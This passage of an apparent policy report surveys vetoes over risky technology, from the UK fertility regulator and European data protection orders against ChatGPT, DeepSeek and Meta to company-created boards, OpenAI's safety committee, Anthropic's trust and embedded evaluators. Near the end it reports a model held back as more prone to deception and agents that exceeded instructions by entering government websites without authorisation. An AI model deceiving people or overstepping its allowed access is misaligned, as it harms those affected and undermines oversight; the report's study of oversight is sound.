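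The authority later backed extending the limit on embryo research from 14 days to 28. Researchers want to study a stage at which some miscarriages and birth defects originate, and they can now keep embryos alive longer than they could in 1984. Critics reply that a limit means little if it moves as soon as scientists can reach it. The HFEA cannot make the change itself, and as of June 2026 its standing orders were still based on the amended 1990 Act. The government seems to expect the authority to continue, because in July 2026 the health department, DHSC (2026), published an agreement on its working relationship with the HFEA that runs to 2029.

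### Why clinics are easier to license

Some of this success depends on how easy the field is to oversee. IVF needs a laboratory, trained staff and a patient who visits in person, so inspectors know where to go. Only one British clinic performs mitochondrial donation, and there have been so few cases that a committee can review each woman's file separately. Eggs and embryos are scarce and nobody can copy them. The 14-day limit works partly because a laboratory can tell how old an embryo is.

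Results are also unusually easy to trace. The HFEA has kept a statutory register of all treatments and their outcomes since 1991, which it believes is the longest-running national database of its kind (HFEA, 2026). Doctors can monitor children born after mitochondrial donation for years, and if a problem appears, the authority can stop approving new patients before many more children are affected. Clinics also have commercial reasons to keep their licences, since they cannot easily move their patients and equipment abroad.

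The authority has much less control when people don't need a clinic. Willows (2026), in *Risk Assessment*, describes the growing use of informal sperm donation, which people arrange outside the licensing system. Licensed clinics may use one donor to create no more than ten families in the UK, but this limit doesn't cover families abroad, and *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* cites reports that sperm is exported once a donor has reached it.

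## Data protection authorities and the power to stop processing

Unlike a British fertility clinic, a chatbot company needs no premises in the countries where people use its product, and it can usually launch there without prior approval. Europe's data protection authorities can order the company to stop using people's data, which may force it to withdraw the product, but they normally act only after the launch.

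### Powers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. "Processing" means doing almost anything with that data, including training an AI model on it. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to do so. One is the person's consent, and another, which AI companies often prefer, is a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh.

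National authorities enforce the regulation with four main powers:

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Restrict or prohibit processing, temporarily or permanently | The organisation can challenge it in court |
| Prior consultation | Advise on a risky project, or prohibit it, before it starts | The organisation judges whether it has to consult |
| Fine | Charge up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The organisation can challenge it in court |
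| Urgent measure | Act at once within the authority's own country, even if another authority leads the case | It lasts three months at most |

The power to ban processing is the closest thing these authorities have to a veto. IAPP's *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, a report on a talk by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, notes that such an order may hurt a company at least as much as a fine. Even a company rich enough to treat fines as a business cost loses the income from a service it has to switch off.

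A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU base. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities can object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead authority. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, among others. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

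### The loss of advance approval in 2018

Under the previous law, a 1995 directive, most organisations had to notify their national authority before they began automated processing, and authorities examined the riskier projects in advance. Some countries went further. In France, organisations generally needed the authority's permission to use fingerprints or other biometric data, and a request counted as refused if the authority did not answer in time.

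The GDPR abolished general notification because it created expense and paperwork but did not always protect people. Organisations must now assess risky projects themselves. They have to consult the authority only if they conclude that a high risk would remain despite their precautions. The authority then has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and it can prohibit the project. If it misses the deadline, the project may go ahead, although the authority can still intervene later. National law can require advance permission for some public tasks, such as those in public health, but most companies can proceed unless an authority stops them.

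The old veto was weaker than it sounds, because an authority that received thousands of notices about payrolls and customer lists could not examine them all properly. But the change matters more for AI than for payrolls, because once a company has trained a model on people's data, it is hard to remove the influence of any one person's data. In 2024, X (formerly Twitter) used Europeans' posts to train its Grok chatbot for more than two months before it offered a way to opt out, according to CPO Magazine.

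### Italy's order against ChatGPT

A data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 exposed information about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante's president issued the order alone because the matter was urgent, and the other members ratified it on 8 April, according to the authority's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

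The order gave four main grounds. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. It had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order banned data processing rather than the chatbot itself, but ChatGPT could not answer Italian users without processing what they typed.

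On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month, according to its *ChatGPT* notice. The company had to explain how it used data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to base the training on consent or legitimate interest, ask users their age, plan a stronger age check, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

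ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, created a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and offered to delete false information when it could not correct it. OpenAI also asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

The ban thus led OpenAI to make concessions within four weeks, some of which helped people outside Italy. But OpenAI kept using the models it had already trained, and children could still lie about their age. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading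 the ban.

### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. In December it announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the regulator and for not running the information campaign, and ordered it to run one for six months. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

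OpenAI challenged the decision in a Rome court, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company guarantee the full amount. A year later, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had authority over the case by the time it ruled. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the DPC formally recognised it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings.

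The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and had sent Ireland only those it considered ongoing. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board said that an unfinished case should move to the new lead authority. She added that under the Garante's approach, nobody would know which authority was responsible until someone had decided what kind of violation had occurred. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

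PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) argues that the lead-authority rule encourages companies to settle in countries whose regulators suit them. The Rome case supports this, since a company under investigation in one country can move the case to another by establishing itself there. The judge's reasoning also has merit, because without the rule several authorities might punish the same conduct in different ways, and other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. Whether the rule protects people depends on what the Irish regulator does with those files.

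The judgment did not cancel the 2023 ban, which had already achieved most of its effect. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the wider record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The subtitle leaves out another Italian fine, against the maker of the chatbot Replika, and is too harsh if it is meant to cover bans and negotiated changes. But large fines are clearly vulnerable to procedural mistakes. PPC Land reports that, in the same month as the judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not considered whether the company had been negligent, although the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

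### Replika, DeepSeek and companies without a local office

In February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante banned Luka, the Californian maker of the companion chatbot Replika, from processing Italian users' data. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people, and found no working age check. In June it suspended the ban, subject to conditions. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks were still inadequate, so the conditions had not fully solved the problem that prompted the ban.

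The Chinese company DeepSeek was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Garante asked what data its chatbot collected and where the company stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it, and the website was still accessible. The Garante also had no practical way to stop people from running DeepSeek's models on their own computers, because the company had published them for anyone to download.

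When a company has no local office, a ban's effectiveness depends mainly on whether the company wants to keep its customers there. OpenAI sold subscriptions in Italy and wanted good relations with European regulators. A company without such interests can ignore the order, and fines are no easier to enforce. Several European authorities, including Italy's, have fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros, with little sign that it will pay.

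An authority can also put pressure on companies that do have a local presence. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it. Removal can cut off new users, but Apple and Google decide whether it happens. The Data Protection Commission (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies whose AI it has supervised, so DeepSeek may have become more cooperative.

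### Ireland's negotiated pauses

The DPC has usually obtained changes to AI products by negotiation. In spring 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would soon train AI on their public posts. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries. In June the DPC asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed. Euronews (2025) wrote that the DPC had ordered the pause, but in 2024 the DPC had welcomed the pause as Meta's decision.

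The DPC then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, partly so that authorities across Europe would apply the same rules. In December 2024 the Board said that a company could sometimes rely on legitimate interest to train AI, but had to show that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest. It added that in a serious case an authority could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

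Meta began training on adults' public posts in May 2025, after a pause of 11 months. The pause led it to give people clearer notices, more time to object and a simpler objection form. Meta kept its basic plan, however, and did not ask for people's consent, which noyb considered necessary. A German consumer group sought an injunction, but a court in Cologne refused it a few days before the training began.

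In August 2024 the DPC had to ask the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The DPC described the action as the first of its kind, according to DLA Piper's *Ireland*. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024). In September X made the commitment permanent, and the DPC dropped the case.

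The commitment probably covered only the posts from those three months, although Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* described it as a promise never to train on Europeans' public posts again. The narrower reading is more likely because in April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of such posts to develop Grok. The DPC was still collecting information at the end of that year.

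In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok and published on X without consent. Kapoor (2026), in *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes*, traces the uproar to a Paris non-profit's findings the month before. By November the concern was Grok Bot, an AI agent that had gathered information about people other than its users. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), X stopped training on this information after the DPC asked it to.

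The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several companies had promised not to train AI on private messages that their agents could read, including messages from people who had never agreed to let an agent see them. The companies had planned to do this, and the DPC obtained this substantial concession before the training took place. However, the statement did not name the companies or publish the terms of their promises, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the companies are keeping them.

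### Advice before launch without a duty to wait

These cases belong to a larger programme in which the Data Protection Commission (DPC) discussed about 180 AI products with companies from 2021 to 2025. Most of the discussions ended in recommendations. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls the arrangement a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that can influence a product's design before anyone's data are at risk. By May 2026, AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

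Early contact with the DPC restores some of the advance scrutiny that Europe gave up in 2018, but not the duty to wait for an answer. A company may contact the regulator because it fears an inquiry or a ban, or because it wants to know what the regulator will tolerate. The DPC insists that early contact is not "advance approval", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. But a regulator that has spent months improving a product may find it awkward to ban it later.

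The DPC has good reason to prefer an agreement, because companies can delay a formal order in court. In April 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over access to Europeans' data by staff in China and gave the company six months to comply with the law or suspend the transfers. TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to delay the order, arguing that it would otherwise have to move thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The DPC replied that a delay would endanger users' rights. The court granted the delay in November but required TikTok to give users more information about the transfers, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling.

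### Is the Irish regulator slow, lenient or captured?

Critics have long accused the DPC of being slow. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The DPC disputed this and later reported that it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it led. The two figures measure different things, because many complaints are settled without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

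The DPC's own annual report contains good evidence of delay. Meta refused one person's 2018 request for a copy of certain data, and the DPC did not issue a preliminary draft decision until October 2025. Favouritism towards technology companies cannot explain the delay in a second case, which involved no foreign company. The DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in 2019, finished its inquiry reports in 2021 and sent out a draft decision in December 2025.

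The charge of leniency rests mainly on disputes with other authorities. In several large cases, the European Data Protection Board made the DPC take a tougher line:

| Case | What the DPC proposed | Result after the Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | Fine of €30 million to €50 million | Fine of €225 million |
| Facebook's targeted advertising, 2023 | Accept Facebook's contract with users as a legal basis, and fine it €28 million to €36 million for poor transparency | Contract rejected as a legal basis, and a fine of €210 million |
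| Facebook's data transfers to the US, 2023 | Suspend the transfers, with no fine | Suspension and a fine of €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the Board also told the DPC to carry out a fresh investigation into sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to direct its investigations. It lost in January 2025, when the EU's General Court ruled that the Board could require a lead authority to widen an inquiry. The law requires each authority to be independent, so the DPC was defending a real principle, but its critics could fairly point out that it had gone to court to avoid investigating a company.

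The DPC's main defence is its record of fines. It has imposed €4.04 billion since 2018, more than half of the total for all European authorities. But at least €1.2 billion of that comes from a case in which the DPC had not wanted to impose any fine. Irish courts must also confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it, which takes years if the company appeals. In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, all from a public education body in Dublin.

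Accusations of capture intensified in autumn 2025, when the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of three data protection commissioners. She had worked for several years in public policy at Facebook and WhatsApp, and critics described her as a former Meta lobbyist. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about the appointment process. The government replied that she had won an open competition. Someone who has worked at a company may also know better than an outsider what to ask it.

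Ireland has a motive for leniency because these companies employ many people and pay a large share of its corporation tax. But Sweeney's appointment cannot explain decisions the DPC made before she arrived. Slowness alone is poor evidence of capture, because the DPC had only 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million in 2025, and it faced companies that contest almost every large penalty. The Board's corrections are stronger evidence of leniency, since a lack of staff does not explain why the DPC proposed such small fines. Those proposals may reflect a cautious reading of the law as much as sympathy for the companies. The corrections also show the value of letting other authorities challenge the lead authority.

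The DPC has formal protection from its own government. Under the GDPR, a government can dismiss a member of an authority only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The DPC also does not keep the fines it collects, which go to the state. These rules prevent some kinds of pressure, but the government still chooses the commissioners and sets the budget.

### Changes to the law on AI training

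In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, unless another law requires consent or people's rights outweigh the company's interest. People would have an unconditional right to object. Companies could also leave traces of sensitive data, such as health information, in a training set if they had tried to exclude such data and removing it would take disproportionate effort.

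Supporters say this would give companies certainty and largely write into law what the European Data Protection Board had already accepted. Critics ask why AI companies should get a special clause when other businesses have to rely on the general rule. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor said the clause on legitimate interest was unnecessary. They objected more strongly to the proposal's plan to narrow the definition of personal data.

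The clause on legitimate interest would make it harder to stop AI training merely because a company had not asked for consent, but an authority could still object to poor safeguards. The narrower definition of personal data could matter more. Information would no longer count as personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could, so an authority could not use the GDPR to ban that organisation from processing it.

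The EU has also adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in the most complex cases. If the authority misses the deadline, that will not by itself stop a company from using the data. Stopping the processing will still require the authority to act.

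## Boards set up by technology companies

A technology company can also create a veto body itself by appointing a board, giving it the power to refuse, and promising to obey it. The constitutional limits on private regulators do not prevent this. The difficulty is ensuring that the company keeps its promise later, when doing so costs money.

In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience on Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The plan worked because the crew, not Odysseus, decided when to untie him. Few company boards have had that much independence from the executives who created them.

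### Google, Axon and the joint board with Microsoft

Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI on 26 March 2019. The council had no power to stop a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

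The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer. In 2019 Axon took its advice not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive publicly proposed such drones for schools. Axon paused the project when the board objected, but nine members still resigned publicly, the strongest protest open to them without a veto.

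Microsoft and OpenAI gave more authority to a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* about the test in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee in a hallway.

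This board formally had a veto, but nobody outside the two companies could tell when one of them ignored it. Another lapse may have involved GPT-4 Turbo. In 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyer contended that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. This remains an allegation, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

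### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, published the charter of its Oversight Board in September 2019. The charter let the board overrule the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on what content belonged on the platform, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). Users who lost an appeal to the company could appeal to the board.

The board has 20 members from around the world. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains that it makes binding decisions on individual pieces of content but can only make recommendations on policy, to which Meta must respond. In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company had set no end date. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

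In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are both members of the board, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. That figure is hard to interpret because a small change to an explanatory page counts the same as a costly change to a product, and because a board that wants its recommendations adopted may recommend what it expects the company to accept.

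Meta kept control of the decisions that matter most to its business. Restoring a post costs it almost nothing. Changing how its systems choose what people see could cost a great deal, and the board cannot order such a change or stop Meta from launching a product. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board could only complain afterwards, and said in April that Meta had announced the change hastily.

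Meta has also kept some control over the board's future. It funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a particular ruling, but its investment is shrinking, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. The board's members have become increasingly interested in AI, and the board wants to work with other companies, but Meta has so far declined to let it do so.

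This ambition is worth remembering when board members recommend their own model to AI companies, as Yoshino and Lemos do in the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Even so, their proposals are more demanding than anything the AI companies have adopted. They want money that the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, published reasons for every decision, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice.

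They concede that moderating content differs from governing AI, but they do not discuss the difference in timing. The board usually reviews a post after Meta has acted on it, and if Meta was wrong to remove it, the post can go back up the same day. A company that has released a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm, so a board for AI would need to act before the release.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

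OpenAI's board had much more power than Meta's. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

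An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, prompted OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, although people often describe the dismissal as a fight over safety. The reasons are still disputed, but the directors were clearly overridden. Nobody had the legal power to reverse their decision, yet they could not run a company whose staff were threatening to leave.

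Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that guardians like these harmed investors and undermined their own mission. Altman stayed, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers left. The paper is right about who left, but a failed attempt to use a power does not prove that the company would be safer if nobody had it. The directors also chose the most drastic measure available to them. A board worried about one model needs a way to stop that model without removing the chief executive.

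### A committee that can halt a release

In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board with the power to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved, Peters reported for The Verge. Altman had previously sat on the committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement with California lets the committee, which now belongs to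 the foundation, require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

This promise is firmer than the earlier ones because OpenAI made it to a public official and cannot drop it just by editing a policy. Directors must also consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter does not, although he can attend its meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, has a similar position.

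Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Unless the committee intervenes, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that its questions and requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of the restructuring, which the group opposes. Live coverage by Lopatto and Field of The Verge reported that the committee had formally delayed models, whereas Kolter described the two formal steps as requests.

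The committee has therefore slowed releases, and management has accepted the delays. Kolter did not identify the models, and the requests may date from before the 2025 agreement. There is no public record of the committee permanently stopping a model or insisting on a delay that Altman opposed. Like the recombinant DNA committee and the research ethics boards, it seems to influence projects mostly by demanding more information. Those bodies could hold up a project until they were satisfied. It is less clear that OpenAI's committee can, because OpenAI has not published the document that defines its authority or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

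Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Without its own staff, a committee like this has to rely on briefings from the managers whose plans it reviews. The group would like OpenAI to report the budget and staff it provides for this oversight.

### Promises that the company can rewrite

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can change it. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, because the framework did not yet describe the safeguards such a model would need. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal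 work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level, saying that it had significantly strengthened its protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Not For Private Gain complained that the company had improvised measures that the framework was supposed to set out in advance. OpenAI did slow down, to its own disadvantage, but it chose the conditions for speeding up again while it was waiting to release the model.

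In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second, narrower document to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and California can penalise the company for breaching it. The older framework calls for halting further development at the critical level and covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer document applies mainly to models it releases. The contrast suggests that OpenAI was unwilling to be legally bound by everything it had promised voluntarily. This does not prove bad faith, since any company would promise less where breaking a promise carries a fine.

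### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model also did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

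The Associated Press called this a delay, while Jackson said OpenAI had scrapped the release. Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same underlying model while it worked on the faults.

OpenAI's management appears to have decided on the delay. The Associated Press attributed it to concerns raised by the company's own researchers, and Jain spoke for the company. Neither report mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Jackson described the decision as "seemingly unilateral", and under the framework Altman or his delegate makes such decisions. The committee may have asked questions that contributed to the outcome, as Kolter said it had with other models, but nobody has shown that it ordered the delay.

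OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. As Jackson also argues, the expense makes the decision hard to dismiss as a publicity stunt. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

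Jackson objects that a private company should not be making this decision. Its rivals may take advantage of any delay, and trailing companies have a strong incentive to ignore similar concerns. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed OpenAI's willingness to stop but wanted a way to find out how it had decided. If the committee had ordered the halt and published its reasons, outsiders could at least have judged the next model by the same standard.

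### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to solve the problem by changing who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors, as Stokel-Walker explains.

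Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, which gives the company some protection from the pressure that helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. But the arrangement also gives great power to people who run the company. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing, the founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in their joint holding company for 90 days.

A majority of Anthropic's board could presumably take the drastic step of replacing the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did, but the board has no clear equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power over a single model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit rule sending decisions about individual models to the board. In its safety policy of October 2024, since revised, Anthropic left those decisions to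 the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, who had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. A duty to inform gives directors a chance to object, but a release can proceed if they say nothing.

Frazier also called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore have been committed to the mission or reluctant to oppose the founders. In July 2026, before the company filed to go public, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust's governing agreement was secret, that trustees served for only a year at a time and that shareholders could override the trust through powers that were poorly understood. Short terms give trustees a reason to avoid a fight, because they soon need reappointment. Stokel-Walker notes that changing the structure would need the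 agreement of several parties, so the founders could not abolish it on their own.

Anthropic has also published a "constitution" for Claude, describing the character and conduct it wants from the model. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel argues that the document needs enforceable rights and oversight from outside the company. Anthropic wrote the document and currently judges whether its own product lives up to it.

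### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a company's work from the inside with access like that of an employee. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
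|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see | What each group's agreed scope covers |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can redact narrowly | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
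| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The company compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority, because a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that the company, its customers or the government will respond.

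That could still be valuable. In the Indian test of GPT-4, the public learned only through a former employee that Microsoft had bypassed the joint board. An evaluator with broad access and a right to publish might have reported it much sooner. The right to publish is more useful if publication delays are short, since a warning that appears months after a release cannot influence the decision to release.

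Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that each company chose its evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Commercial research ethics boards raise a similar worry, because their clients can take the next study elsewhere. Evaluators may fear losing access if they publish harsh findings, unless a law guarantees that access, as some people now propose. However, METR and similar groups depend on a reputation for honesty, and a company that expelled them after a critical report would draw attention to the criticism.

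### The defence that insiders are faster and know more

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that legislation is essential but slow, and that companies should also govern themselves. Yoshino and Lemos agree that legislators will still be responding to one generation of technology when companies have moved on to the next. OpenAI's actions in August and September 2026 are good evidence for this view. Its staff could read the test results without negotiating for access, and the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra without having to prove to a court that the model was dangerous.

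Critics reply that speed is of little use without independence. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that teams inside AI companies dedicated to the public good will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* criticizes companies for enforcing their own rules when it suits them and governments for regulating when it is politically expedient.

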